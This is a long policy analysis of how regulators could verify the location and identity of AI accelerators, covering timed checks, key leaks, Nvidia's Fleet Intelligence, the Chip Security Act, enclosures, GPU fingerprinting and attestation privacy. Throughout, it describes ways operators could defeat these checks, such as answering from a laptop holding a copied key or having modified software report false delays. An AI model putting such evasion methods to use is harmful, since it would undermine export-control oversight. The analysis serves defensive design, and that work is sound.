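The timer locates the device that computed the signature. If the signing key can't leave the chip, that device is the chip itself. But an operator that has extracted the key can run the chip in Shenzhen and put a copy of the key on a laptop down the street from the server. The laptop might answer in half a millisecond, and the overseer would record the chip as within 50 km of Singapore.

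Tee and Happel argue in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that timed checks are vulnerable because someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its keys. They propose recognising each GPU by characteristics of its hardware instead, and their method correctly re-identified up to 100% of GPUs in small-scale tests.

An owner reset doesn't affect the location check when the signing key is rooted in the factory secret. The Caliptra-based accelerator, for example, kept its identity key when its buyer burned new field entropy. If checks placed it within 1,000 km of Singapore the week before the sale and within 900 km the week after, both results belong under the same entry in the register. The chip doesn't have to store anything between checks, because each exchange gives a new limit on its distance and the server keeps the result. Location checks are therefore less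 vulnerable to resets than licences or usage counters.

An owner-held key is less suitable for location checks. If the identity key doesn't certify the owner's key, replacing the owner's key breaks the location record. A certificate from the identity key would fix this, but an OpenTitan owner who had exported the Owner Identity key could still answer location checks from anywhere, without a reset.

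Many servers need an owner-installed program to receive the nonce, pass it to the chip and return the signature. If the seller wipes the server's disks before a sale, the wipe also erases this program. The chip still has its identity key but can't answer until the buyer reinstalls the program, so the overseer gets no response. Notice of the sale would explain why. If the program kept its own signing key on the disk, the wipe would destroy that key too, and its replacement would have to be linked to the chip.

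### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

The closest thing to such a system in commercial use is Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia designed largely as a maintenance tool. In its launch announcement, Nvidia describes it as a free service for companies that manage large numbers of GPUs. The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent is open source, so customers can inspect what it collects, and it can't change the server's configuration. It sends Nvidia's service readings such as power use, temperature, memory errors and faults in the links between GPUs. The service then alerts the customer to chips that are overheating, idle or likely to fail.

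Once a day, or whenever the customer asks, the agent also collects signed measurements from each GPU and sends them to Nvidia's remote attestation service. The customer sees a pass or a fail and can download a report covering all its GPUs. Nvidia offers this attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, so the buyer of the used H100 could use Fleet Intelligence to monitor the chip's temperature but not to prove its identity.

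Nvidia's announcement doesn't explain how the service would measure location. The service lets customers view their GPUs by "compute zones", which can be groups of servers enrolled at the same site. If customers assign servers to zones themselves, a zone shows only where the customer claims a server is.

Press reports describe something closer to a timed check. In December 2025, an Nvidia official said that the software would estimate a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia-run servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026), citing The Register, reports that the agent collects the network delay along with its other readings, and that a certificate installed in the GPU at the factory authenticates all the data.

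Whether an operator can understate the delay depends on who measures it. If an Nvidia server times how long the GPU takes to return its own signature on a fresh nonce, the operator can't shorten the result. If the agent measures the delay on the operator's machine and sends Nvidia the figure, a modified agent could report 2 ms when the real delay was 40 ms. Having the GPU sign the figure afterwards wouldn't help, because the signature would show only that the GPU had received it. It is unclear from public accounts which method Nvidia uses.

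#### The requirement of 30 November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the US to use Fleet Intelligence, as part of an expansion of its export-control compliance programme. They must use the tool to verify which chips they have, and where, for audits by the US Commerce Department, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia will also visit customers after delivery to check that the chips are still in their authorised locations.

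Nvidia said the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that the share of GPUs covered can't be calculated, because Nvidia gave no total for GPUs in use. For comparison, one estimate is that over 450,000 advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Nvidia didn't announce a start date or list the chip models that the requirement covers. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the company disclosed no penalties for customers that don't comply.

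Nvidia's new requirement is aimed at businesses like the smaller cloud company that bought the used H100. But Voltgrid News interprets the requirement as a condition of buying from Nvidia, and this company bought its chip from another data centre. A company that bought only used chips might never have to accept that condition. Even if the smaller cloud company installed the agent, its H100 couldn't attest, although TRT World reported in 2025 that Nvidia was exploring ways to bring location checks to Hopper and Ampere.

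### CSET's comparison of methods

The most detailed comparison of ways to locate exported chips is *Tracking AI Chips*, a 2026 report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Feldgoise described its findings to Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. The report covers physical inspections, inspections by post or video, inventory software, and electronic methods of finding a chip's position. The electronic methods include satellite positioning, estimates based on the networks a chip connects to, and timed checks, which CSET calls ping-based location verification.

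CSET's researchers asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timed checks met all four criteria. The others were not secure enough, and some also failed on accuracy or verifiability. This finding conflicts with Avellar and Grunewald's proposal to inspect randomly chosen chips by post. Their deadline of 24 to 48 hours may be long enough to fly a chip back from a neighbouring country. A chip that arrives on time is useful evidence that its owner can still get hold of it, but it doesn't show where the chip was working the day before.

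CSET's researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the two remaining methods, timed checks and physical inspections. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed checks. This result holds across the range of values simulated, but it depends on assumptions that all the scenarios share. CSET concludes that the most effective system would probably combine timed checks with a small number of physical inspections.

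Inspections cover cases that timed checks can't. Timed checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to CSET, as reported by Tech Times and relayed by Voltgrid News. Over fibre, an error of 32 km corresponds to about a third of a millisecond in the round trip. Such a check could easily distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen, but not reliably from Johor Bahru, a Malaysian city about 25 km away. It also couldn't reliably distinguish between data centres in the same city.

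The formula places the chip within a circle around the server, so to show that it is within 32 km of a given spot, the overseer would need a server very close to that spot and a chip that replies almost instantly. This hardly matters for most export cases, because the overseer only wants to know which country the chip is in.

Timed checks also find nothing while chips are in transit or in storage, and a smuggler who knows about the check can keep a chip off the network. The system would then detect most diverted chips because they fail to reply. The timer gives stronger evidence about the chips that do reply, since an untimed reply shows only that a chip still exists. The overseer can clear every chip that replies quickly enough and send inspectors to look for the rest.

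Timed checks would give the Bureau of Industry and Security leads to investigate and would force smugglers to spend money on evasion, but Feldgoise didn't present them as a way to end smuggling. Feldgoise said it is impossible to know how much smuggling those costs would deter.

### The Chip Security Act

*Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, describes a US rule under which certain foreign data centres could receive chips only if they could verify that the chips had stayed in the intended country. The rule listed delay-based checks as one way to do this. It was part of the Biden administration's AI diffusion framework, which was no longer in effect by May 2025.

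That month Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, introduced the Chip Security Act. As introduced, it would require advanced AI chips in export-control categories 3A090 and 4A090 to have "chip security mechanisms" before export, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Exporters would have to report credible evidence that someone had diverted a chip, tampered with it or used it without authorisation. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its version in March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the Commerce Department would also have to study further safeguards against theft and misuse.

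The bill doesn't prescribe timed checks. According to the CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for it, companies could use periodic on-site audits instead, which would suit data centres with no internet connection. The companies would do the checking and hold the location data, and would notify the government only if they had credible evidence of a problem. The group also quotes a clause against kill switches and geofencing (disabling a chip outside a permitted area). The bill therefore stops short of what IAPS imagined in 2024, which was that regulators might remotely lock or slow down chips in restricted places.

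Congress has not yet passed the act, but its chances have improved quickly. By early November 2026, the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, and the Trump administration had discussed it with lawmakers without endorsing it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include it in the final package, according to people familiar with the negotiations cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. They said the text had changed little. Both chambers still have to pass the defence bill, and Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

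#### The dispute over feasibility

Chipmakers have resisted the bill. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a July 2025 letter in which industry called tracking burdensome. In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Hoefer (2025) argued that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale, that operators can disable location signals or route them through proxies, and that lawful companies would bear the costs while smugglers adapted.

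The objection about proxies holds for internet addresses but not for timed checks, because a proxy delays the reply. The bill would accept periodic checks, so the objection about real-time tracking does not apply to it. Operators can disable the signals, but this draws attention to the chip if someone keeps a register and follows up when a chip stops responding.

The evidence on whether chipmakers could build the checks has moved in the bill's favour. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reported in May 2025 that a firmware update might be enough. By December 2025, Nvidia was privately demonstrating its own software. Foster has since said that Nvidia told him privately it can locate its chips, according to Βλαχάκης's *NVIDIA* (2026), published on the Greek site Techblog. A company that plans to make location checks compulsory for its customers can hardly claim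 that they are impossible. No public demonstration has yet shown, however, that Fleet Intelligence can withstand an operator who is trying to cheat.

The protection that location checks provide would therefore depend largely on the standards the Commerce Department writes. ASF and GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes the bill's requirement that the department issue these standards, which matters to anyone designing a chip. GeoComply sells location checks, so it has a commercial interest in the bill passing. The standards could require a server outside the owner's control to time a signature from a factory-rooted key, a check that would still work after an owner reset or through an ordinary proxy. They would provide less protection if they accepted a figure from software on the operator's server, even if both methods met the bill's general description of location verification.

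The burden of location checks on operators is harder to judge. The CAIS Action Fund argues that operators already track the power use and temperature of every GPU, so confirming that a chip is within a 50-mile radius would add little work. That seems right for a connected data centre with recent chips. A site with older chips or no internet connection would need inspections, and paying people to account for hardware is expensive. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* reports that companies once had employees follow chips from the factory to their destination and account for every sealed crate, which was costly and open to abuse.

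Hoefer's best point is that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. A GPU in Singapore might be serving a US company's customers in the region, or it might be training models for an intermediary with ties to China. The timed reply would be the same, and accurate, in both cases, because a Chinese company can rent the chip over the internet without moving it. The Standard reports that a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the Commerce Department regulate such rentals.

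## When the identity key itself can no longer be trusted

Timed replies, licences and register entries all depend on a private key that has never left its chip. Anyone with a copy of the key can use a laptop to reply in the chip's place, and an owner reset doesn't fix this, because it doesn't change the identity key. The risk of a leak depends on who has the chip, how long they have it, and which attacks the manufacturer tried to prevent.

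### Why oversight is harder than cloud privacy

Confidential computing guards against the cloud company, which has the hardware. But the company usually has little reason to attack it, since it would lose customers if anyone found out. A dishonest employee would have to get past guards and colleagues. A customer who is still worried can rent from someone else.

When a regulator inspects a company, the company owns the building and employs the guards. The buyer of the used H100 might keep it for five years with nobody watching, could practise on other H100s first, and may also have more to gain. In the smuggling case that CNAS described, 2,400 H100s in servers cost $120 million, or about $50,000 each, and a copied key could hide the sale of one such chip to a forbidden buyer. The regulator can't choose a different supplier, because it has to work with the chips already in data centres.

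### What manufacturers promise

Nertney and Mandakolathur say confidential-computing mode should withstand software attacks, attacks on the cryptography, attempts to restore old software or data, and "basic physical attacks". They exclude "sophisticated physical attacks" and denial of service, such as disconnecting the GPU's power. A cloud customer would experience that as an outage, but a regulator would be left with a chip that doesn't respond.

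Nvidia uses "basic physical attacks" to mean eavesdropping with devices on the connections between components, including the connection to the server's memory. But Nvidia relies on the maker of the server processor to protect that memory. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that Intel treats physical interposition on the memory bus as out of scope. The Hacker News (2025) reported that AMD takes the same position and plans no countermeasures. Nvidia's stated goals therefore include a protection that the two processor makers don't promise. Hillier and Zhang's ownership-transfer specification also doesn't cover physical attacks, so a chip can follow it exactly and still be vulnerable to them.

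In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that they could extract attestation keys from current server processors with inexpensive equipment, which also let them break Nvidia's GPU attestation, SecurityWeek reported. The Hacker News found no evidence at the time that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory.

#### The processor's key and the GPU's key

The keys in that research belonged to the server processor. Intel explains in its attestation documents that a GPU alone doesn't provide a complete protected environment. The GPU relies on a protected virtual machine on the processor, and the processor's attestation key signs the reports about that virtual machine. Someone with a copy of this key can sign false reports that the virtual machine is protected. The GPU's own reports depend on a different key, which Nvidia fused into the GPU.

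A regulator that sends its own nonce to the GPU and checks the signature against its register doesn't need the processor's key, so this kind of leak wouldn't let a laptop impersonate the registered H100. But the regulator could no longer trust what it had learned from software in the protected virtual machine. That would include the training records that Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are developing, which rely on this kind of protection to show which software ran.

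The fused key may not be safe either. Tee and Happel warn that it could be extracted, citing published work on chip security and Nvidia's own exclusion of advanced physical attacks, but they don't report having extracted a key themselves. That exclusion is reason enough for a regulator planning to rely on the same chips for years to prepare for a leak.

### Recovering from a leak

How much an overseer can repair depends on which secret has leaked:

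| What leaked | What restores trust | Can the register keep the same identity key? |
|---|---|---|
| Owner secret | An owner reset, after which the identity key certifies a new owner key | Yes |
| Attestation key, through a firmware flaw | Fixed firmware and a restart, if the key depends on the firmware | Yes |
| Fused secret | Nothing inside the chip; the manufacturer revokes the certificate | No |
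| Manufacturer's certificate-signing key | New certificates for the same public keys | Yes, if a reliable list of them exists |

#### Revoking one chip

Revocation works only if someone notices the leak. If the same key answered from Singapore and Frankfurt within a second, and both replies were fast enough to be local, there would have to be two copies of the key. A careful smuggler would avoid this kind of detection by keeping the real chip away from the overseer's servers and letting the laptop answer every challenge, so the regulator would see what looked like a chip working normally.

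Revocation can also hurt an innocent buyer. If the seller copied the H100's key before the sale, the buyer has a genuine GPU but can no longer use the key to prove the chip's identity. The regulator could keep the chip in the register with a note that its key is unreliable, and check it by inspection instead.

#### Renewing keys after a firmware fix

Intel fixes security flaws in SGX through a process it calls TCB recovery (the trusted computing base, or TCB, is everything that SGX's security depends on). Intel can change some of these components through software and others through processor firmware, but the processor's logic is permanent. After a fix, the attestation service can report machines that lack it as out of date. Patched machines don't always get the best result, because some settings, such as running two threads on each processor core, can require further changes. A regulator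 would have to decide in advance which results to accept.

It would also have to set a deadline. Intel suggests a grace period, because marking every unpatched machine as out of date at once could cut off many legitimate users. But during that period, anyone who has already copied a key can keep using it.

A firmware fix can't repair a flaw in permanent circuitry, and the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* says this applies to the memory-encryption hardware involved in the 2025 research. New keys on the same machine would be as exposed as the old ones. Intel's "UpToDate" status shows that a machine has the available fixes, but not that its key is still secret.

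#### Why a fused secret is harder to replace

Some chips derive their attestation key from the fused secret F and a firmware measurement. Updating the firmware gives such a chip a new key, which a thief who has only the old attestation key can't compute. The update doesn't protect the new key if the thief has F, because manufacturers publish firmware measurements for verifiers to check, and the thief can combine the new measurement with F just as the chip does.

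An owner reset, by contrast, replaces a secret input, so a thief who knows F but no longer has access to the chip can't compute the new owner key.

The same principle could give a compromised chip a new identity. CHIPS Alliance already advises owners of new Caliptra chips to burn field entropy and trust only the resulting LDevID. A regulator could apply this advice to a used chip with a free slot if an inspector watched the buyer burn the new value and recorded the public key. This could protect an honest buyer whose seller had stolen F. It would do little against an owner who had personally extracted the secret and could do so again.

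The new identity would also depend on owner-controlled storage. If the buyer later sold the chip and the next owner burned more field entropy, the LDevID would change, and the identity key could no longer reliably link the chip to its new LDevID. An owner reset that was harmless before the leak would now break the chip's register entry, so the regulator would have to supervise every later reset.

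### One chip's key or the manufacturer's

Someone with one chip's identity key can impersonate only that chip. To hide 1,000 diverted accelerators, a smuggler would have to extract 1,000 keys separately. A leak that takes great effort and exposes one key matters less to a regulator than an easy method that works on every chip of a model.

With a manufacturer's certificate-signing key, the same smuggler could certify any number of invented keys, and a verifier that accepts any genuine H100 would accept them all. None would match a chip already in the regulator's register, but new entries could be fake. The regulator would have to stop registering chips based on a certificate alone, and check those added since the leak against factory records.

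Recovery also depends on where the leaked key sits in the certificate chain. Nvidia, for instance, could revoke a leaked provisioner key and certify the affected chips again under a new one. If Nvidia's root key leaked, every verifier would have to replace its trusted copy of the root certificate, and no higher key could be used to certify the replacement.

Manufacturers also have keys for signing firmware. Someone who stole one might install firmware that made genuine chips sign false reports. On a chip that follows DICE, the certificates would show an unfamiliar firmware hash, which a verifier could reject. The overseer might get no such warning if the chip's attestation key doesn't depend on the firmware.

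### Enclosures and inspections

Manufacturers can make physical access harder to exploit by putting the accelerator in a secure enclosure. Petrie and Aarne distinguish between enclosures that reveal tampering and those that respond to it. A seal that shows damage may deter a company that wants to appear compliant, since an inspector might notice the damage, but it won't deter a government that has decided to break an agreement openly. For that case, they propose a response that permanently disables the accelerator before an attacker can extract its keys or bypass its controls.

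One possible response is to destroy the fused secret by burning the remaining fuses. This takes power, so an enclosure that protects chips in storage would need a battery. It also in effect lets the owner reset the chip at will by damaging the enclosure. The response must therefore disable the accelerator as well as erase the identity key. Otherwise, a smuggler could damage the enclosure to get a working, anonymous chip.

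False alarms would then be expensive. If 0.5% of enclosures triggered by mistake each year, a register of 10,000 chips would lose 50 working chips a year, slightly more than the 45 that would fail anyway at the rate Avellar and Grunewald cite. The enclosure must also let heat out and either allow repairs or tolerate the failure of some parts. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers might accept an added cost of 1–2% in typical cases, 5% if regulations required it and 20% with strong support from their leadership.

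Protection inside the chip leaves less to attack, but Petrie and Aarne think a larger enclosure may still be necessary to keep tools away from the chip's surface. Manufacturers could add enclosures to existing accelerators sooner than they could redesign the chips. However, these added enclosures might be easier to separate from the accelerator, or an attacker might divert some chips before they had enclosures.

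#### Visits without a lead

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* recommends inspections to follow up leads from timed location checks, but a copied key produces no lead because the laptop holding it replies on time. Some visits should therefore be random. If an owner had copied the keys of 500 out of 10,000 chips and moved those chips elsewhere, inspectors who asked to see 60 chips at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If the owner had moved only five, the chance would be about 3%. The same arithmetic applies to broken seals, so inspections deter large-scale tampering much better than they deter a few isolated cases.

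Nvidia is continuing its practice of visiting sites to check chips' locations, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). An inspector looking for a leaked key would also have to examine the seals and recognise the chip without its key.

Overseers can also monitor a data centre from outside its chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) builds on proposals to tap or limit the network traffic of AI clusters. Such monitoring doesn't require a trustworthy key in each accelerator, but someone has to protect the monitoring equipment.

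### Fingerprints from manufacturing variation

A physical unclonable function (PUF) generates a chip's secret from small physical differences between chips, and an overseer can also use those differences as a fingerprint of the chip. El Español, drawing on a 2026 article in IEEE Spectrum, describes fingerprints for Nvidia's H200 as a possible addition to cryptographic keys and location checks. An owner reset changes stored values but not the silicon, so the fingerprint should survive it.

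Tee and Happel ran the H200 experiment. Their program makes the GPU's many processing units race to increase a shared counter. Each unit records the value it reads, and the resulting order depends partly on small hardware differences. The overseer chooses a number, called a seed, that determines which thread in each unit takes part and how long it waits. A new seed gives a new fingerprint, so a reply to an earlier seed won't match.

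Tee and Happel rented 24 H200s and ran the program on each one ten times with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in total. They used eight runs from each set of ten as the register, then tried to identify the GPU behind each of the other two by finding the registered fingerprint with the smallest total difference. A single run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time. When they took the better match from two runs, they made no errors, and the 95% confidence interval for accuracy was 98.5% to 100%.

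That is a good result for 24 chips, but a register needs more certainty. At 98.8%, one round of checks on 10,000 chips would produce about 120 errors, and the interval for paired runs is compatible with as many as 150. Tee and Happel expect a larger register to need more measurements per chip. They also list the effects of age, transport, restarts and temperature as open questions.

#### Time and secrecy

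Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, which is long enough to make location checks difficult. Moving a chip from Singapore to Shenzhen adds about 26 milliseconds to a round trip over fibre, or 0.9% of the running time. An operator who made the program 1% faster, for instance by raising the GPU's clock speed, could hide the move. A separate, faster exchange to measure the distance wouldn't solve this, because a laptop with the stolen key could answer the timed part while the distant GPU supplied the fingerprint. The overseer needs a much shorter program or one whose running time nobody can reduce.

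The overseer must also record fingerprints before the sale, while it still trusts whoever has the chip. Weekly checks for five years would use 260 seeds. At eight runs per seed, registration would take about 100 minutes per GPU. An H100 sold years ago has no such record, and a measurement now would only fingerprint whichever chip the current owner presented.

Unlike a list of public keys, these records have to stay secret, because anyone who stole them could look up the right answer to each challenge. MIT (2026) identifies relying on secret fingerprint data on outside servers as a general weakness of such schemes. Its engineers have developed a manufacturing method that avoids storing the data outside the chip, but it can't help GPUs already in service. An operator might also learn to simulate a GPU well enough to predict its replies. Tee and Happel suggest keeping several different fingerprinting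 programs in reserve, so that breaking one wouldn't be enough.

#### Other kinds of fingerprint

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) measures how long each processing unit takes to reach different parts of a GPU's memory. This pattern barely changed during six hours at full load on an RTX 5090, a consumer GPU. The method needs neither a manufacturer's key nor administrator access. It distinguished the RTX 5090 from a different model every time, but that test doesn't show it can tell two GPUs of the same model apart. Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research for that. They say their method suits cooperative operators and isn't tamper-proof, since an operator can refuse to run it.

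Another kind of "fingerprint" is found in finished AI models. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* reports that the research group UnemploymentLabs found statistical patterns in published model weights that matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The patterns arise because software divides the initial random numbers among a GPU's processing units, and the count of these units differs between chip families. They can suggest which family a developer used and roughly how many chips, but not which individual GPUs, where they were, or whether anyone broke export rules.

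## Who should control the root of trust

Hardware fingerprints don't depend on a manufacturer's key, but they are too slow and too new to replace one. An overseer will therefore rely on whoever certifies identity keys and signs firmware, and Nvidia does both for the H100. Owners, cloud customers, second-hand buyers and foreign governments each have reasons to object to this.

### Schoen's case for the owner

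Schoen (2003) made the classic objection from the owner's side in *Trusted Computing*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group. The paper discussed plans to put TPMs and related features into home computers. Schoen accepted that the hardware would improve security, but objected that remote attestation treats a change the owner makes on purpose the same as a change made by a virus.

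Without attestation, a website can't verify which browser a visitor uses. When Microsoft's MSN briefly refused to serve rival browsers, users set their browsers to identify themselves as Microsoft's. Attestation would reveal the false identification, so a company with market power could demand a signed report from every visitor and turn away anyone who used a competitor's software. Schoen feared that attestation would also be used to shut out Samba, a free file server whose developers had worked out Microsoft's protocol by studying it. In another example, a program fetches a list of banned documents and refuses to display them, and an owner who altered the program to ignore the list would fail attestation.

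Some developers replied that attestation was voluntary, since owners could turn off the TPM or decline to send a report. Schoen answered that a right to refuse means little if refusing cuts people off from services they need. EFF (2004) later told the Trusted Computing Group that TPMs could shift the balance of power within the PC and threaten competition.

Schoen's remedy was "Owner Override", an idea Boing Boing had already published in *Making trusted computing safe for Democracy* (2002). An owner sitting at the machine could order it to sign a report describing whatever software the owner chose. A virus couldn't give that order, so a bank could still detect tampering that the owner didn't know about. An employer could still control its staff's computers, because the employer would hold the owner's credentials. According to Schoen's *Give TCPA an Owner Override*, the companies in the Trusted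 Computing Group resisted the idea.

### Why an overseer can't accept the override

Schoen admitted that Owner Override rules out any use in which someone must trust a computer but not its owner. His examples in 2003 were preventing cheating in online games and in volunteer computing projects such as SETI@home. A regulator checking the buyer's H100 is in the same position. With an override, the buyer could run the flawed firmware version 5 and have the chip report version 6. The false report would still have a genuine signature, a fresh nonce and valid certificates.

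The regulator might still be able to identify the chip, because Schoen's override changes the description of the software but not the keys. But the regulator could no longer trust the reported firmware, security settings or usage count. The override would also have to prevent owners from changing any public keys listed in the report, because otherwise an owner could have the chip certify a key stored on a laptop.

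An owner's right to erase secrets causes no such problem:

| What the owner may do | What the owner gets | What the overseer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Erase the owner's secrets | Old data becomes unreadable | The same identity key with a new owner key |
| Refuse to attest | Nobody receives a report | Silence |
| Choose what the report says | Freedom to run any software unnoticed | A false report that passes every check |

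An overseer can notice an erasure or a refusal and decide how to respond, but it can't notice an override. The law could therefore give owners an unconditional right to erase their own secrets and still require every report to be true. That right would have to exclude usage counts and other oversight state, which designers would need to store separately.

Schoen's fear of abuse applies to data centres too. A chipmaker could deny support to customers who run a rival's software, using the same reports that a regulator relies on. A post from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2003) compared Owner Override with a law against misusing attestation and didn't choose between them. It warned that such a law would be hard to enforce because companies might easily pass off an anticompetitive motive as a security measure. For accelerators under oversight, however, only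 the law works. It could limit who may demand a report and what the report contains. A regulator needs the chip's identity, firmware, security settings and any agreed counters, but it doesn't need to know which programs a customer runs.

### Anonymous attestation

Permanent keys are a privacy problem for cloud companies and their customers too. Two customers could compare their reports and discover that they had used the same machine. A competitor could rent machines from a cloud company and estimate the size of its fleet from how often the same keys came up.

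Group signatures avoid this. Each chip has its own private key, but a single public key checks the signatures of every chip in the group. The verifier learns that a genuine chip signed the report, but not which one. The TPM's version is called direct anonymous attestation, and Intel's is called Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID). In SGX, an Intel program called the quoting enclave uses EPID when a processor attests to someone outside the machine, according to slides from INCOSE Israel. Intel's newer attestation for servers uses ordinary certificates for each machine instead. Many smartphones carry similar group keys that can prove a phone's model, according to IETF's *IDevID Considerations* (2022), a draft on factory-installed identities.

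If chips use fully anonymous signatures, a regulator can't use a register to count them. If the regulator sends 1,000 challenges and gets 1,000 valid replies, the replies may have come from 1,000 chips, or from one chip that replied every time while the other 999 were in another country. The regulator also can't tell which chip has stopped replying.

Both schemes have an option that would help. The verifier supplies a name, and the chip uses it to compute a pseudonym:

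pseudonym = H(name)^f

Here *f* is the chip's secret, and H turns the name into an element of a mathematical group in which nobody can feasibly work back from the pseudonym to *f*. The chip proves that it used its certified secret without revealing that secret. The same name always gives the same pseudonym, but nobody without *f* can link a chip's pseudonyms for different names. A regulator that always used the name "chip register" could therefore recognise each chip, while customers who each used a different name couldn't tell whether they had dealt with the same chip.

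The chip would have to let only the regulator use that name, or a customer could request the same pseudonym. Someone would also have to record each chip's pseudonym at the factory, since the regulator couldn't later work out which physical chip it belonged to.

### How AMD lets a cloud company hide its chips

AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) describes simpler ways to hide a server processor's identity. They are part of SEV-SNP, a feature that protects a customer's virtual machine from the cloud company running it. The specification doesn't cover accelerators, but an accelerator could offer the same choices.

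Each report has a field for a number unique to the chip. By default, the chip signs the report with its own key, which it derives from its permanent secrets and its firmware version. The cloud company can change both the number and the key:

| Setting | Chip number in the report | Signature | What a regulator can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Shown | The chip's own key | Which chip replied |
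| Number masked | Zeros | The chip's own key | Which chip replied, after a search |
| Provider's key | Shown | A key shared by the provider's machines | Which chip replied, if the shared key hasn't leaked |
| Provider's key, number masked | Zeros | A key shared by the provider's machines | Only which cloud company the chip belongs to |
| Signing turned off | Shown or zeros | Zeros | Nothing it can trust |

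Masking only the chip's number hides little from a regulator that has a list of public keys. The signature still matches only one chip's key, and a computer could check it against a register of 10,000 keys within seconds. Because the key changes with the firmware version, the register would need a new certificate after each update. AMD's server supplies these certificates to anyone who gives it the chip's number.

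The cloud provider's key hides much more. AMD holds a separate secret for each provider that enrols. The provider sends AMD a chip's number and firmware version. AMD derives a signing key from the provider's secret and the firmware version, then encrypts a copy that only that chip can use. All the provider's machines with the same firmware version therefore sign with the same key, so IETF's *CoRIM-SEV* (2024), a draft format for reference values, has verifiers file reports signed with this key under the provider instead of the chip.

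AMD still learns which chips received the key, so a regulator could ask it for a list. But the list would show only which chips a company had requested keys for, not which ones it still had in its racks. A leaked key would also do more damage, because it could sign for every machine on that firmware version.

A cloud company could satisfy both its customers and a regulator by combining AMD's settings, which let it forbid the use of the chip's own key separately for each virtual machine. It would mask the chip's number everywhere and forbid the chip's own key in all its customers' virtual machines, but start one small virtual machine for the regulator in which that key is allowed. Customers would then see only the cloud company's key, and the regulator would get a report that matches one entry in its register. The regulator needs its own virtual machine because when the cloud company's software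 requests a report directly, the chip fills the space for a nonce with zeros, so the regulator couldn't tell whether the report was fresh.

An accelerator could follow the same principle and use its permanent key only to answer the overseer. A chip register therefore doesn't require every customer to know which chip they are using.

### How a manufacturer could block a resale

Chip designs such as DOT and OpenTitan let a seller release a chip without the manufacturer's help. Another widely published procedure doesn't. Pritikin, Richardson and colleagues, in *Bootstrapping Remote Secure Key Infrastructure (BRSKI)*, set out an internet standard, RFC 8995, for adding routers and similar equipment to a company's network:

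1. The device leaves the factory with a permanent identity and a built-in key for checking the manufacturer's signatures.
2. The buyer connects it, and the buyer's registration server asks the manufacturer's service for a voucher.
3. The service signs a voucher that tells the device which network to trust.
4. The device checks the voucher and joins that network.

A factory reset protects the seller's secrets, but the device then needs a new voucher, which requires the manufacturer's consent. The manufacturer can therefore stop a second-hand sale by withholding consent.

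The best argument for giving manufacturers this power is that it helps combat theft. If an owner reports a device stolen and the thief tries to enrol it, the manufacturer can refuse the request and see where it came from. A regulator could use the same method against diverted accelerators, because a smuggler who reset a chip to remove the previous owner would still need the manufacturer's permission to use it.

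But Pritikin and colleagues describe how a manufacturer could refuse to recognize a legitimate buyer as the new owner. It might disapprove of the sale, have stopped supporting the product, or want the buyer to pay an annual support fee first. It might refuse because of the buyer's location, mistaking a multinational's own equipment for grey-market goods, or because it believes a false report of theft. A chipmaker would have another motive, since used H100s compete with its new chips.

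The manufacturer's veto is also of limited use for enforcement, because a device needs a voucher when it joins a network but not when it restarts normally. Pritikin and colleagues therefore expect vouchers to be rather ineffective at enforcing licence terms. A smuggler who obtained one voucher under a false name could use the device until its next factory reset.

From each request, the manufacturer also learns which device the buyer has, when the buyer activated it and the internet address of the buyer's registration server. The manufacturer can follow a device from one owner to the next, although it may know the owners only by pseudonyms. A regulator might welcome this second record of sales, but a buyer might not want a supplier to have it.

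Pritikin and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce this dependence:

- Owners could store long-lived vouchers in case the manufacturer's service became unavailable. A seller who kept one might use it to take back a device after selling it, so the manufacturer's service keeps a log of vouchers that the buyer can check.
- The manufacturer could deposit its signing keys with a third party, which would take over if the manufacturer went out of business.
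- A device could let its owner replace the built-in key that checks vouchers. The seller could then issue the buyer's voucher.
- A device could also let its owner replace the permanent identity.

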